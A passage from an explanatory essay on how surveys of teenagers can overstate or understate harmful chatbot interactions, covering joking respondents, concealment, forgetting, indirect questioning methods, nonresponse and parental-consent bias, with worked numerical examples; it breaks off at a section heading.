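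Pew's age pattern doesn't apply to teenagers either. The traps flagged adults under 30 more often than older adults, but Mercer warns against concluding that young people answer badly, because bogus respondents often pretend to be young. This creates a different risk for surveys of minors, since an adult who wants the reward might pose as a teenager. Researchers could not use voter records to catch this person, because the records don't cover 13- to 17-year-olds.

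Teenagers who give false answers as a joke are a bigger concern than jokers in adult panels, and random sampling doesn't exclude them. A probability panel removes most of the people who take surveys for the money, but a fourteen-year-old whose household was picked at random can still make things up. Phillips, Felt and colleagues suggest in *A Response to Cimpian and Timmer (2020)* that surveys at home may get fewer false answers than surveys at school.

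### How far false answers could move the chatbot figures

There is no evidence that any survey in the table, including Hinduja and Patchin's, contains many false answers. In Hinduja and Patchin's survey, only 9% of chatbot users called a chatbot biased, so at most 9% can have said yes to every item.

If 9% of users really ticked everything, the rate of encouragement of suicidal thoughts among the rest would be about 4% instead of 13.0%. The share with at least one bad experience would fall only from 47.1% to 42%. If 2% ticked everything, which would be closer to what researchers found in Add Health, the two figures would be 11% and 46%. Teenagers who habitually say yes could therefore account for most of the reports of encouragement of suicidal thoughts while hardly affecting the overall share with a bad experience. The limit does not apply to teenagers who choose only the most shocking items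 as a joke.

Robb and Mann could check for bogus respondents using data they already have, because their sample came partly from a probability panel and partly from an opt-in one. If a much larger share of the opt-in group reported frequent discomfort, even after adjusting for age and amount of use, bogus respondents would be a likely reason.

### Boys and thirteen-year-olds

Hinduja and Patchin found that boys and 13-year-olds reported bad experiences at higher rates, which needs an explanation. According to Florida Atlantic University, 13-year-olds also reported more encouragement towards self-harm and suicidal thoughts, and white teenagers generally reported more bad experiences than other groups.

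These differences may be real. Boys in the survey were more likely than girls to have used a chatbot and, among users, to have sought friendship or support from it, so they had more chances to be harmed. Younger teenagers may be easier to pressure. Maheux (2026) analysed records of what young people typed, which don't depend on survey answers, and found that their use of AI may involve sex, romance and violence, especially among younger users. This makes higher exposure at 13 more plausible, although a violent or romantic theme isn't itself a harm.

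False answers could produce the same pattern. *Adolescents with same-sex interest* (Kaltiala-Heino, Lindberg and colleagues, 2019), which used a Finnish school survey, excluded pupils who complained of at least six of eight faults in the school building and also claimed to brush their teeth less than once a week. This removed 1.6% of boys and 0.4% of girls at an average age of about 15, and 0.6% of boys and 0.1% of girls at about 17. Boys and younger pupils were more likely to give this suspicious combination of answers, although some boys may really brush that rarely. False answers at these rates could create a gap of about one percentage point between boys and girls, but not one of ten points.

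Hinduja and Patchin found more harm among heterosexual teenagers than among LGBTQ+ teenagers. Joking explains this result poorly, because jokers in earlier surveys often claimed to belong to a minority, which would raise the harm reported by teenagers recorded as LGBTQ+.

The pattern could fit respondents who always click the first option. In Pew's questionnaire, "a man" comes before "a woman", and "White" is the first race listed. If a survey of teenagers used that order, put "heterosexual" first and listed ages from 13 upwards, someone who always clicked the top answer would be recorded as a white, heterosexual 13-year-old boy. If "yes" also came before "no", he would be recorded as having suffered every harm on the list. This is a conjecture, but Hinduja and Patchin could test it by checking the order of their options, and a future survey could randomise the order.

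Comparing the results with RAND's second survey, which used a probability panel, does not settle the question. AJMC (2026) reports that girls and young women had about twice the odds of boys and young men of using a chatbot for mental health advice, after adjustment for other characteristics. The odds for 18- to 21-year-olds were nearly four times those for 12- to 14-year-olds. In Hinduja and Patchin's survey, by contrast, boys were more likely than girls to report using chatbots for emotional or mental health support. Either the two questions captured different behaviour or the samples differed, and false answers are only one way samples can differ.

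The two explanations make different predictions, which researchers could test.

| Check | If boys and 13-year-olds really suffer more harm | If the pattern comes from false answers |
|---|---|---|
| Trap items, such as an invented chatbot | The gaps remain among those who pass | The gaps shrink or vanish among those who pass |
| Implausible combinations | Teenagers who report harm give ordinary answers elsewhere | Many of them also claim extreme height or several rare illnesses |
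| Comparison across items | The gaps vary with what each group uses chatbots for | The gaps are proportionally largest for the rarest items and also appear in unrelated questions |
| Amount of use | Reports of harm rise with use | Reports are common even among those who barely use chatbots |
| Re-interview | Most teenagers repeat the claim and can describe the exchange | Boys and 13-year-olds withdraw more claims or cannot describe them |

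No single check is decisive. A teenager may mistake an invented chatbot for one of the many obscure real ones, so a survey needs several trap questions. Re-interviews are more informative because they concern the event itself, but a withdrawn claim is ambiguous. Reason's *Disappearing Drug Users* describes research in which 82% of pupils' claims to have used cocaine and 85% of their claims to have used heroin had disappeared by the second survey, when the pupils were 12 and a half on average. A commentary on that research attributed this mostly to invented first answers, but some pupils may have decided to deny real use. Similarly, a girl who truthfully reports that a chatbot encouraged her to hurt herself might later deny it because she worries that her parents will find out.

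Re-interviews also require researchers to know who gave which answer. According to ESPAD, a European school survey on alcohol and drugs, the validity of such surveys is high, but pupils must trust that their answers are anonymous. A follow-up interview could therefore expose some false reports but discourage true ones. One compromise is to ask again within the same anonymous questionnaire, as Litman and colleagues did, and invite the teenager to describe what the chatbot wrote.

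### What screening removes

Phillips and colleagues, two of whom had published with Cimpian on the subject, object that his screen included pregnancy, asthma and carrying a gun to school. All three are more common among young people from sexual minorities, so the screen can remove honest members of the group under study. The critics also call the cut-off arbitrary. In one analysis, Cimpian's team had to delete 10% to 20% of the data before the differences between groups changed significantly. A smaller difference after deletion doesn't prove that the deleted answers were false, and some differences in health persist after screening.

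Phillips and colleagues also point out that researchers have mostly assumed, without asking the pupils, that odd answers are pranks. Confusing questions, poor reading, tiredness and data-entry errors can all cause them too. Phillips and colleagues prefer simple attention checks, such as an instruction to mark B, because these have one right answer and are unrelated to a pupil's identity or health.

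Even a sensible screening rule can exclude teenagers who answered truthfully. For *Aspects of Gender and Sexuality*, Finnish researchers excluded all 1,449 pupils who gave an age below 14 or above 16, though they acknowledged that a few 17-year-olds might really be in those classes. *Family Characteristics, Transgender Identity and Emotional Symptoms in Adolescence* describes a rule that treats a report of very poor hearing, sight and mobility together as a joke, which would exclude any pupil who really has all three disabilities.

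The danger of mistaking honest teenagers for jokers is greater in research on chatbot harm, because the teenagers most at risk may have the most extreme true answers. A screen that counts extreme answers could easily misclassify a boy who truthfully reports that he talks to a companion chatbot for six hours a day, hurts himself, hardly sleeps and has no friends.

Suppose a survey reaches 950 honest teenagers, of whom 19 have had a harmful interaction, and 50 false responders who all claim to have had one. The survey reports a rate of 6.9%, although the true rate among the honest teenagers is 2%. A screen then removes 40 of the false responders, 19 honest teenagers who had no such interaction and 6 who did. The new rate is 2.5%, which is close to the true rate, but 10 of the 23 remaining cases are false and the screen has removed almost a third of the real ones. Anyone who used those 23 cases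 to find out which teenagers are most vulnerable could still get the wrong answer.

Researchers can limit this damage by choosing trap questions unrelated to health, identity or heavy chatbot use, and by setting the cut-off for flagging respondents before they see the results. They can also publish each rate with and without the flagged respondents, along with the age, sex and reported harms of those they removed.

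## Teenagers who leave out things that did happen

Screening out invented cases from a survey does not recover the real ones that teenagers left out. Some keep quiet because they are embarrassed or afraid of losing their phone. Others have forgotten the conversation or never saw anything wrong with it. Better privacy should help with embarrassment and fear, but not with forgetting.

### Embarrassment and fear of consequences

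*Social desirability bias* is error caused by people changing their answers to look acceptable. It can raise or lower a measured rate. Respondents in the earliest US National Election Studies overstated turnout by 10 to 15 percentage points, because voting is respectable. Drug use is not respectable, and *Sensitive questions in surveys* (Tourangeau and Yan, 2007) reports that among people whose drug use had been confirmed by a clinical test, 30% to 70% under-reported it.

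Tourangeau and Yan conclude that such misreporting is common and mostly deliberate. People edit their answers to avoid embarrassment in front of an interviewer or trouble with someone else who might find out. How much they misreport depends partly on whether they have anything embarrassing to report. Concealment therefore affects only the true cases, so it lowers a question's sensitivity without changing its false-positive rate.

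Thorn asked young people why they hadn't turned to anyone after a potentially harmful online experience. Embarrassment or fear of being judged was cited by 38%, while 23% worried about trouble with their family and 19% about not being allowed to use a platform. Among those who had kept quiet about an online sexual interaction, such as a request for nude photos, 45% cited embarrassment, up from 17% in 2020. Fewer than 100 people answered each version of the question. The experiences involved other people, not chatbots, but a girl whose role-play with a chatbot turned sexual has much the same reasons to keep quiet.

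Thorn also found that preteens had become less likely to tell anyone about online sexual interactions. About 21% of the 9- to 12-year-olds who had had one told nobody in 2025, compared with 7% to 11% in earlier years. These percentages are based on few children. About one in six of the 346 preteens surveyed, or roughly 58, had had such an interaction, so 21% is about 12 children. At the earlier rates, four to six of the 58 would have told nobody.

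Those 12 children did report their experiences in the survey, which promised anonymity. Children who don't tell parents or friends may therefore still disclose in a questionnaire, so Thorn's figures can't be used to estimate how many cases its survey missed. Thorn does warn that stigma may have lowered its rates.

Some students also hide that they use AI at all. Hamilton, Nnam and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck in a Spiral*, interviewed 19 computing undergraduates in the United States, who described closing tabs and dimming their screens. Most concealed their AI use from classmates and teachers, though eight were comfortable telling close friends or people who already used AI openly. Du and He (2026), in *Enabling and Inhibitory Pathways of Students' AI Use Concealment Intention*, surveyed 1,346 Chinese university students and found that those who feared being judged were more inclined to hide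 their AI use. Students who saw AI use as stigmatised or risky, or who found the rules unclear, tended to fear judgement more.

Both studies concern adults and coursework, where an admission might lower a student's marks, and Du and He measured students' intentions rather than their behaviour. If younger teenagers behave similarly, however, a survey could miss cases before it reaches the questions about harm. Suppose that 600 of 1,000 teenagers use chatbots and 60 of those users (10%) have had a harmful interaction. If 30 users deny using chatbots, including 15 of the 60, the survey finds 45 cases among 570 users, or 7.9%. A follow-up question cannot recover the missing 15, because surveys normally don't put it to people who say they don't use chatbots.

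### What privacy changes

The best-known evidence that teenagers report more when they have privacy comes from an experiment that Turner, Ku and colleagues published in *Science* in 1998. They randomly assigned 1,690 participants in the National Survey of Adolescent Males, aged 15 to 19, to answer questions on paper or on a computer. The computer group heard and saw each question and typed the answer, so nobody nearby could tell what they were answering. They were at least three times as likely as the paper group to report sex with other males, injecting drugs and sexual contact with people who inject drugs.

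The difference was smaller for carrying weapons and for violence. *Assessment of Factors Affecting the Validity of Self-Reported Health-Risk Behavior Among Adolescents* (Brener, Billy and Grady, 2003), a review of such experiments, reports no difference for sex with a female. We would expect this pattern if boys were hiding whatever carried the most stigma. Education Week's *Survey Method Unveils More Risky Behavior* (1998) quoted the vice president of a policy group who feared that all the statistics behind national policy were underestimates.

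The experiment can't establish that. The computer read the questions aloud, which may have helped boys who struggled with the paper form, so the increase could come partly from better understanding. The researchers also had no independent record of who had done these things. Because all three behaviours are rare, a few extra false admissions from boys who felt unobserved could also multiply the reported rate.

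Later experiments in schools found much less advantage in using a computer. *Comparison of Paper-and-Pencil Versus Web Administration of the Youth Risk Behavior Survey* describes a 2008 CDC study in which whole classes answered on paper or online. Among 5,227 pupils, the method made a detectable difference for only 7 of 74 behaviours, and chance would produce about four at the usual 5% threshold. In an earlier experiment with 368 adolescents in St Paul, Minnesota, the paper group reported more of most behaviours than the computer group. *An Evaluation of Computer-Assisted Self-Interviews in a School Setting* attributes this to the layout of computer rooms, since the pupils who sat closest to others reported the least. The advantage of a computer seems to depend on whether anyone else can see the screen.

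An interviewer has a clearer effect on what teenagers report. Brener, Billy and Grady describe a test for a national drug survey in which 36% more adolescents reported drinking in the past 30 days when they filled in the form themselves than when an interviewer asked the questions. The difference among adults was negligible.

Teenagers also report more when surveyed at school than at home. *An assessment of the effect of data collection setting* (Kann, Brener and colleagues, 2002) compared a 1993 school survey of 13,420 pupils with a 1992 household survey of 3,201, and reported substance use was higher in the school survey. The surveys also differed in other ways, and a higher rate isn't necessarily more accurate. For smoking, though, a biochemical test can check the answers. In one comparison of 11- to 15-year-olds, the school survey gave a higher smoking rate than the household survey,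 and its rate was closer to the test results.

A parent in the room may explain part of the gap. *Sources of Error in Substance Use Prevalence Surveys* cites several studies in which adolescents reported less drinking and drug use when a parent was present during a household interview. In one of these studies, they reported more when friends were present. The studies did not randomly assign parents to be present, so the families in which a parent stayed may have differed in other ways.

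Most of the chatbot surveys described earlier have no interviewer, which helps reduce omissions. But a teenager who answers at home, on a survey that a parent has agreed to, may reasonably wonder who will see the answers. Survey companies could at least ask at the end whether anyone else could see the screen, and publish separate rates for teenagers who say no.

### Forgetting

According to Brener and colleagues' review, a respondent has to understand the question, search their memory, judge whether what they remember is good enough, and then answer, and they can make errors at every stage. Placing an event in the right period is especially hard. When one study asked 182 high-school pupils about violence, their estimates did not differ significantly whether the question covered one month, six months or twelve. In a much larger survey of final-year pupils, the drug and alcohol use they reported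 for the past 30 days, multiplied by 12, exceeded what they reported for the whole year.

Young people also forget serious experiences, or at least don't report them. The review describes a study in which some young people reported suicidal thoughts over a short period. In a separate assessment covering their whole lives, 19% of them did not report any.

Researchers can compare people's memory of their digital media use with device logs. Parry and colleagues (2021), who pooled such comparisons in *A systematic review and meta-analysis of discrepancies*, found a correlation of about 0.38 between reported and logged use, which means that people's answers account for only about 14% of the variation in logged use. This weakens one of the checks for false answers, which is whether reports of harm rise with the amount of use. If teenagers misjudge how much they use a chatbot, a real link between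 use and harm will look weaker than it is.

The 0.38 can't be converted into a share of forgotten incidents, because remembering one conversation is a different task from estimating hours. In research on other behaviour, teenagers recall vivid events better than dull ones, and report things they do often less consistently than things they do rarely. So a fifteen-year-old who asks a chatbot twenty questions a day will probably remember being told to kill herself, but is less likely to remember one bad answer about painkillers from last winter, even if it was dangerous. The cases teenagers recall would then be more dramatic, on average, than the full set.

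Asking about a shorter period reduces forgetting, but the survey will also find fewer cases. Teenagers could be asked to look through their saved chats before they answer, although the survey would still miss anyone who deletes embarrassing conversations. Diaries can also miss embarrassing behaviour. In a study of 211 high-school pupils, those who reported exercising or skipping meals to lose weight had recorded this in a seven-day diary, but those who reported fasting, vomiting or taking laxatives had not. Some may not have done these things that week, but Brener, Billy and Grady think shame is the more likely reason.

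The CDC has measured how stable teenagers' answers are by giving the same questionnaire twice. Brener, Kann and colleagues (2002), in *Reliability of the 1999 Youth Risk Behavior Survey Questionnaire*, did this with 4,619 high-school pupils about two weeks apart, using sealed envelopes to match the two forms without names. They summarised agreement with a statistic called kappa:

kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

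The agreement score is 100% when every pupil gives the same answer both times, and zero when the answers match no more often than chance. The average over 72 questions was 60.7%. For 22.2% of the questions, the overall rate also changed significantly between the two occasions.

Similar overall rates can hide many changed answers. In the first survey, 9.1% of pupils said that someone had at some time forced them to have sexual intercourse, and two weeks later 10.3% did. With a kappa of 65.8%, these rates imply that about a quarter of those who first said yes later said no, while a larger number changed from no to yes. Because the question covers a pupil's whole life, anyone who changed from yes to no must have given one wrong answer, but the test cannot show which.

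*Reliability of the 2021 National Youth Risk Behavior Survey Questionnaire* (Everett Jones, Brener and colleagues, 2024), a smaller repeat, found somewhat better agreement among 588 pupils, with an average kappa of 68%. Yet the share who said that someone had threatened or injured them with a weapon at school in the past year fell from 9.2% the first time to 5.5% the second. The researchers suggest that pupils may have thought about the question in between and remembered the timing differently. No published chatbot survey appears to have had a test of this kind. Such a test would not detect concealment even if agreement were perfect, because a pupil who hides the same thing both times gives consistent answers.

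### Not recognising an exchange as harmful

Some teenagers remember the conversation and would happily describe it, but answer no because they don't think it harmed them. The swimmer who liked her starvation diet is one example. Similarly, many adolescents who smoke now and then don't think of themselves as smokers, and Brener, Billy and Grady give this as one reason why these adolescents under-report smoking.

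Respondents can interpret even apparently plain words differently. When the CDC asked students what counted as sexual intercourse, 93% included vaginal sex, 62% anal sex and 22% oral sex. "Sexual conversation with a chatbot" is vaguer than any of these terms. One teenager may count a romantic story that ends with a kiss, and another may leave out an explicit scene because the characters were invented.

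Teenagers who misunderstand a question can also report something that didn't happen. Some adolescent outpatients reported a suicide attempt on a form, then explained in an interview that they had hurt themselves without meaning to die. A survey question about whether a chatbot "encouraged suicide" could both miss real cases and count false ones.

The most common reason young people gave Thorn for telling nobody about a potentially harmful experience was that it was not a big deal (40%). Many of them may have been right. More privacy would not lead those who were wrong to report the experience, because they are not hiding it.

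Teenagers may leave out harmful advice because they didn't see it as harmful. A survey can reduce this problem by asking what the chatbot wrote and letting the researcher judge whether it was harmful. A teenage swimmer who was given an extreme diet and thought it was good advice would answer yes to "Has a chatbot ever given you a plan for eating very little?" but no to "Has a chatbot ever given you harmful advice?" Such questions have to be specific, so a questionnaire needs many of them, and some teenagers will answer each one falsely.

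### Asking indirectly

Researchers have looked for ways to let people admit something without anyone knowing they have. Thorn asked some questions about people the respondent knows instead of about the respondent. These questions are easy to answer, but if thirty classmates have heard about the same girl, the survey can count one case thirty times.

A *list experiment* avoids that problem. The researcher splits the sample at random into two groups and gives the first a list of harmless statements, for example:

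- I have used a chatbot for homework.
- I have asked a chatbot for a joke.
- I have used a chatbot to plan a trip.
- I have argued with a chatbot about sport.

Each teenager reports only how many of the statements are true, not which ones. The second group gets the same list plus a fifth statement, such as "A chatbot has sent me sexual messages". Because the groups are alike apart from chance, any difference between their average counts should come from the added statement:

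estimated share = average count with the extra statement − average count without it

Suppose that 1,000 chatbot users take part, 500 in each group. If the counts average 1.90 in the first group and 1.95 in the second, the difference of 0.05 means that an estimated 5% of users have received sexual messages. A user's count reveals that they received such messages only if all five statements are true for them, so the harmless list should include something rare.

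A list experiment is less precise than a direct question because teenagers' answers to the harmless statements also vary, which adds noise to the estimate. If the counts have a standard deviation of 1, the standard error of the difference is √(1/500 + 1/500), or about 6.3 percentage points, and the 95% confidence interval runs from −7% to 17%. If the same 1,000 users answered a direct question honestly, the interval would run from 3.6% to 6.4%. The list experiment would need about 84,000 users to match that precision.

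A list experiment can be less accurate than a direct question, even if it gets more truthful answers, because its random error is larger. Suppose half of the affected teenagers deny the experience when asked directly, but everyone answers the list experiment truthfully. The table shows how many respondents the list experiment needs before its typical error, counting both bias and chance, is smaller than that of the direct question with the same sample size.

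| True share | Direct question finds | Respondents needed for the list experiment to do better |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 20% | about 100 |
| 5% | 2.5% | about 6,400 |
| 1% | 0.5% | about 160,000 |

A list experiment is therefore useful in an ordinary survey when the experience is common but embarrassing. But it would need a sample more than forty times the size of Hinduja and Patchin's to measure something that has happened to one user in a hundred.

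The method doesn't remove false answers either. Respondents who always pick the highest number answer 4 in the first group and 5 in the second, so they add as much to the estimate as real cases. Those who pick at random average 2 in the first group and 2.5 in the second, so each counts as half a case. If 4% of the sample answered at random, the estimate would rise by two percentage points.

In *randomised response*, the researcher sees the teenager's answer but not which question it answers. The teenager privately tosses a coin. On heads, they answer the sensitive question, and on tails, they answer a harmless one with a known rate, such as whether their birthday falls in the first quarter of the year. If 15% of the sample say yes, and about 25% of people have such a birthday, the harmless question accounts for 12.5 points. The remaining 2.5 points come from the half who got the sensitive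 question, so the estimated rate is 5%. With 1,000 respondents, the margin of error is about plus or minus 4.4 points, which is smaller than the list experiment's but still about three times that of a direct question.

The few trials of randomised response with adolescents found little that ordinary questionnaires had missed. Brener, Billy and Grady describe one with 133 pupils at a school clinic, in which the method gave marginally higher rates for alcohol but not for marijuana or cocaine. In two larger studies of smoking, it gave only slightly higher rates or agreed closely with ordinary questionnaires. This is mildly reassuring about private questionnaires, but 133 pupils are too few to reveal modest under-reporting, and a teenager may find a sexual conversation with a chatbot harder to admit than smoking. The method also requires young people to answer whichever question the coin toss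 assigns them, and some who get the sensitive question will probably say no anyway.

### Whether the two errors cancel out

In a given survey, the harms that some teenagers invent could offset those that others hide, but only if there happened to be as many false cases as missed ones. Inventing and hiding harms have unrelated causes, so there is no reason to expect this.

The same error rates can make a survey overstate a rare harm and understate a common one, which shrinks the difference between them. If half of the teenagers who experienced a harm don't report it and 2% of the others falsely say they did, a harm that has affected 1% of users appears to have affected 2.5%, and one that has affected 10% appears to have affected 6.8%. The measured difference is then less than threefold, although the true difference is tenfold.

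The balance between exaggerating and understating can also differ between groups. In a survey of 3,144 pupils about sexual behaviour, described by Brener, Billy and Grady, researchers asked afterwards how honest the answers had been. Most pupils said they had been very or completely honest, but boys were more likely than girls to say they had exaggerated, and girls were more likely to say they had understated. These later answers may also be untrue. But if the pattern holds for chatbots, it could make a comparison between boys and girls misleading even when the total is right.

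In a hypothetical survey of 1,000 boys and 1,000 girls, 10% of each group have had a harmful interaction with a chatbot. Of the 100 boys who have had one, 80 report it, and 72 of the other 900 boys wrongly say they have had one. Only 40 of the 100 affected girls report it, and 9 of the other 900 girls wrongly say they have had one.

| | True cases | Cases reported | Of which false | True cases missed |
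|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boys | 100 | 152 | 72 | 20 |
| Girls | 100 | 49 | 9 | 60 |
| Total | 200 | 201 | 81 | 80 |

The overall rate is almost exactly right, yet boys appear to suffer harm three times as often as girls. Hinduja and Patchin could have found higher rates among boys partly because some girls didn't report harm they had experienced. Trap questions would not reveal this because they only detect false claims.

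Underreporting can also make changes over time hard to interpret. In Thorn's survey, the share of boys who reported an online sexual interaction fell by 12 percentage points between 2024 and 2025. Over the same year, among young people who had told nobody about such an interaction, the share who cited embarrassment rose from 29% to 45%. The fall among boys could mean that fewer had these interactions or that fewer were willing to report them.

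## Samples reached through parents

In many chatbot surveys, a parent decides whether a teenager reaches the questionnaire, and privacy can encourage honest answers only from teenagers who reach it. Pew, RAND and Thorn reached minors through a *parent-gated sample*, which a young person can enter only if a parent joins, consents or installs software. If the parent ignores the invitation, the teenager may never hear of the survey. Families that take part may differ from the others in the experiences the researchers want to count.

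### From 3,516 invitations to 1,458 pairs

McClain and colleagues report the numbers at each stage of Pew's autumn 2025 survey. The polling company Ipsos ran the survey on its own probability panel. Ipsos gives members without internet access a connection and, if they need one, a device. For this survey, it invited members who had already said they had a child aged 13 to 17.

| Stage | Number | Lost since the previous stage |
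|---|---|---|
| Parents invited | 3,516 | |
| Parents who responded | 2,331 | 1,185 |
| Parents confirmed as eligible | 2,067 | 264 |
| Pairs in which parent and teenager both finished | 1,458 | 609 |

Eligible parents answered questions about one teenager, chosen at random if they had several, and Ipsos asked them for permission to contact that teenager. The 609 families lost at the last stage may therefore include parents who refused permission, parents who stopped partway through and teenagers who didn't want to answer.

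Pew's study-level response rate is 45%, or 1,458 responses from the 3,252 parents left after excluding 264 ineligible ones. This counts every parent who never replied as eligible. It also covers only people who had already agreed to join a panel, which most people don't do. Including losses from recruitment and from members leaving the panel, the cumulative response rate is 1.2%.

In RAND's second survey, adult panel members similarly gave written consent for minors in their household, who then decided for themselves whether to take part. McBain and colleagues invited 1,727 people aged 12 to 21, and 1,009 (58.4%) responded. This rate isn't comparable with Pew's 45%, because RAND counted invited young people, while Pew counted invited parents. RAND's calculation therefore leaves out any parent who had already refused to enrol a child. It also leaves out everyone who declined to join the panel,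 so it isn't comparable with Pew's 1.2% either. RAND offered the survey only in English, whereas Pew also offered Spanish.

### How nonresponse distorts a rate

*Nonresponse bias* is error that arises when those who take part differ, on the thing measured, from those who do not. Its size depends on two quantities:

respondents' mean − full mean = nonresponse share × (respondents' mean − nonrespondents' mean)

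For a yes-or-no question, the mean is the share who would say yes. Suppose that 45% of the invited teenagers respond, and that the rate of harmful interactions is 12% among those who respond and 20% among the 55% who don't. The full rate is 0.45 × 12% + 0.55 × 20%, or 16.4%. The survey's estimate is therefore 4.4 percentage points too low, which is more than a quarter of the true rate.

In practice, nobody knows the 20% rate among nonrespondents. If none of them had a harmful interaction, the full rate would be 5.4%, and if all of them did, it would be 60.4%. Without an assumption about the nonrespondents, the survey data can't narrow this range. With a response rate of 1.2%, the same calculation gives a range from 0.1% to 98.9%. Pew's published margin of error, plus or minus 3.3 points, covers only the chance variation from drawing a sample, not the uncertainty about nonrespondents.

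Nonrespondents are unlikely to be so extreme, and a low response rate doesn't prove that a survey is wrong. If what the survey measures is equally common among respondents and nonrespondents, the bias is zero however few people respond. The US National Academies describe a 2008 compilation by Groves and Peytcheva, which found very little correlation between the nonresponse rate and the bias across 59 specialised studies. But *Against All Odds* cites a 2018 meta-analysis of 69 papers in which higher response rates went with less bias. The response rate is therefore a weak guide to accuracy, though probably of some use.

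The bias can also differ between questions in the same survey. Teenagers who respond may use chatbots for homework about as often as other teenagers do, but have sexual conversations with them unusually often or rarely. The survey's estimate could then be accurate for homework use but far off for sexual conversations.

### What weighting can repair

Pollsters correct for some nonresponse by giving more weight to people from under-represented groups. In RAND's second survey, 56.5% of respondents were female and 9.3% were Black. Weighting changed these shares to 48.8% and 13.0%, in line with the population. Weighting removes the bias if respondents in each group resemble that group's nonrespondents.

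A survey that recruits through parents can underestimate harm if it misses more of the girls who don't get on with their parents. In an invented example, 600 of 1,000 fifteen-year-old girls get on with their parents and 400 don't. Harmful interactions have affected 5% of the 600 and 20% of the 400, which makes 110 girls, or 11%. The survey reaches 360 girls in the first group but only 60 in the second. If these 420 girls are typical of their groups, 30 of them have been affected, and the measured rate is 7.1%.

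Weighting by age and sex can't correct the rate, because all of the girls are fifteen. Multiplying cases and non-cases by the same number makes the 420 girls stand for 1,000 but leaves the rate at 7.1%. To correct it, the researchers would have to ask each girl how she gets on with her parents and know how many girls in the population would give each answer. RAND weighted by age, sex, race and region, none of which measures how young people get on with their parents.

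Weighting also cannot make a survey represent people it had no chance of reaching. Pew weights its sample to match 13- to 17-year-olds who live with parents, so its results don't describe teenagers in residential care or those living on their own.

### When parents have to say yes

School surveys provide better evidence about parental consent, because some researchers have data on pupils whose parents never signed a form. Under *active consent*, a pupil can take part only if a parent agrees, usually in writing. Under *passive consent*, researchers inform the parents and include the pupil unless a parent objects.

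Requiring active parental consent sharply reduces participation. *The Change From Passive to Active Parental Consent on Sample Composition* (Koning and van der Rijst, 2026) cites a meta-analysis of 11 studies with response rates of 30% to 60% under active consent and 90% to 100% under passive consent. *Methods, strategies, and incentives to increase response to mental health surveys*, a systematic review, includes one trial that randomly assigned schools to active or passive consent. The response rate was 29% with active consent and 79% with passive, although the reviewers judged the trial to have a high risk of bias.

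Most parents who don't return a consent form don't object to the study. *Parents' perceptions of parental consent procedures for social science research* cites an earlier study in which parents who didn't return the form were about ten times more likely to agree than to refuse. If forgetful parents had children with the same experiences as everyone else's, the lost forms would only make the sample smaller.

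Children whose parents sign consent forms do seem to differ from other children, but not in every respect. Shaw, Cross and colleagues (2015), in *Bias in student survey findings from active parental consent procedures*, studied 3,496 Australian pupils aged 12 to 14. The parents of 35% had signed a form, and the rest took part under passive consent. Pupils who bullied others were less likely to have signed consent. Each extra point on the bullying scale was associated with 28% lower odds after adjustment for age, school type and academic standing, a result that was only just statistically significant. Depression, anxiety and having been cyberbullied did not predict whether a parent had signed. A survey of only the pupils with signed consent would therefore have included too few bullies but about the right share of cyberbullying victims.

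Teenagers harmed by chatbots may have more in common with the victims of bullying than with the bullies, which is mildly reassuring. But some harmful interactions begin when a teenager seeks out something dangerous or forbidden, and these teenagers may be as hard to reach through their parents as bullies are.

Other studies found that requiring active parental consent loses young people with more problems. Esbensen, Miller and colleagues (1999), in *Differential Attrition Rates and Active Parental Consent*, surveyed pupils under passive consent and later asked their parents for active consent. At-risk pupils were under-represented among those whose parents agreed. *Passive versus active parental permission* (Chartier, Vander Stoep and colleagues, 2008) reports that participation in a school district's depression screening in the US Pacific Northwest fell from 85% to 66% when the district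 switched from passive to active consent. The fall was uneven, with differences among groups at higher risk of depression.

In the third study, *Active (Opt-In) Consent Underestimates Mean BMI-z and the Prevalence of Overweight*, 36.3% of pupils took part when parents had to opt in, compared with 84.4% when parents could opt out. The opt-in sample underestimated the share of girls with obesity by 6.4 percentage points. The two samples came from different study periods, so the consent method may not explain all of the gap.

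More reassuringly, *Passive versus Active Parental Permission in School-Based Survey Research* (Eaton, Lowry and colleagues, 2004) compared the two types of consent among 13,195 pupils at 143 US schools and found no significant difference for 24 of 26 risk behaviours. But even in the schools with active consent, 77.3% of pupils took part, compared with 86.7% in those with passive consent. With 22.7% missing, a ten-point gap between pupils who took part and those who didn't would shift a measured rate by only 2.3 points. Eaton and colleagues limit their conclusion to surveys with high response rates, so it offers little reassurance about a survey with a 45% response rate.

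Koning and van der Rijst found that only 50.9% of 691 pupils remained in a study of alcohol after their Dutch school switched to active consent partway through. Those who dropped out had drunk more, but they were also older, more often girls and more often in higher education, which doesn't fit the usual picture of an at-risk group. When the researchers considered several characteristics together, drinking did not predict who dropped out. Some pupils were at least 16 and could decide for themselves, and the study couldn't separate refusals by these pupils from refusals by parents.

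Koning and van der Rijst suggest that some parents wanted to shield their daughters from questions about alcohol. This is speculative, but parents might react the same way to a survey about sexual conversations with chatbots. The sample would then miss some girls with protective parents, whether or not those girls have had any bad experiences.

Sensitive questions can increase selection bias. A US survey covered pupils in 9th and 12th grade, the first and last years of high school. The 2,705 pupils with written parental consent received the full questionnaire, while the 3,533 with passive consent received a version without questions about sex. The answers about sex therefore came only from pupils with written consent, who were more likely to be White and to live with two parents, according to *Selection Bias Related To Parental Consent in School-Based Survey Research* (1995).

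*Assessment of participation biases for a confidential non-anonymous adolescent study* (Hetzel, Boivin and colleagues, 2019), a French study, comes closer to the design of the chatbot surveys, which reach young people at home. The researchers collected usable anonymous questionnaires from 1,559 of 1,666 middle-school pupils (94%). They then asked whether the pupils would join a similar survey sent to their homes, without anonymity to the researchers, and whether their parents would agree. Only 60% said yes to both.

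Pupils with more difficulties were less willing. The researchers identified nine characteristics that predicted refusal, including a poor living environment, poor social relationships and living with a single parent. Of the pupils with none of the nine, 74% said that they and their parents would agree, compared with 19% of those with six to eight. Pupils who had been sexually abused had half the odds of saying this that other pupils had, after adjustment for age and sex, and pupils with suicidal thoughts had odds about a third lower.

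Halving the odds that affected pupils take part lowers the measured rate by less than half. If 5% of pupils have had an experience and 60% of everyone else takes part, about 43% of the affected pupils will take part, and the measured rate will be 3.6%. This would be a serious error, but smaller than the threefold overstatement that false answers produced in the earlier example of a rare harm. The French pupils were also only predicting what they and their parents would do.

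### Teenagers who are hard to reach this way

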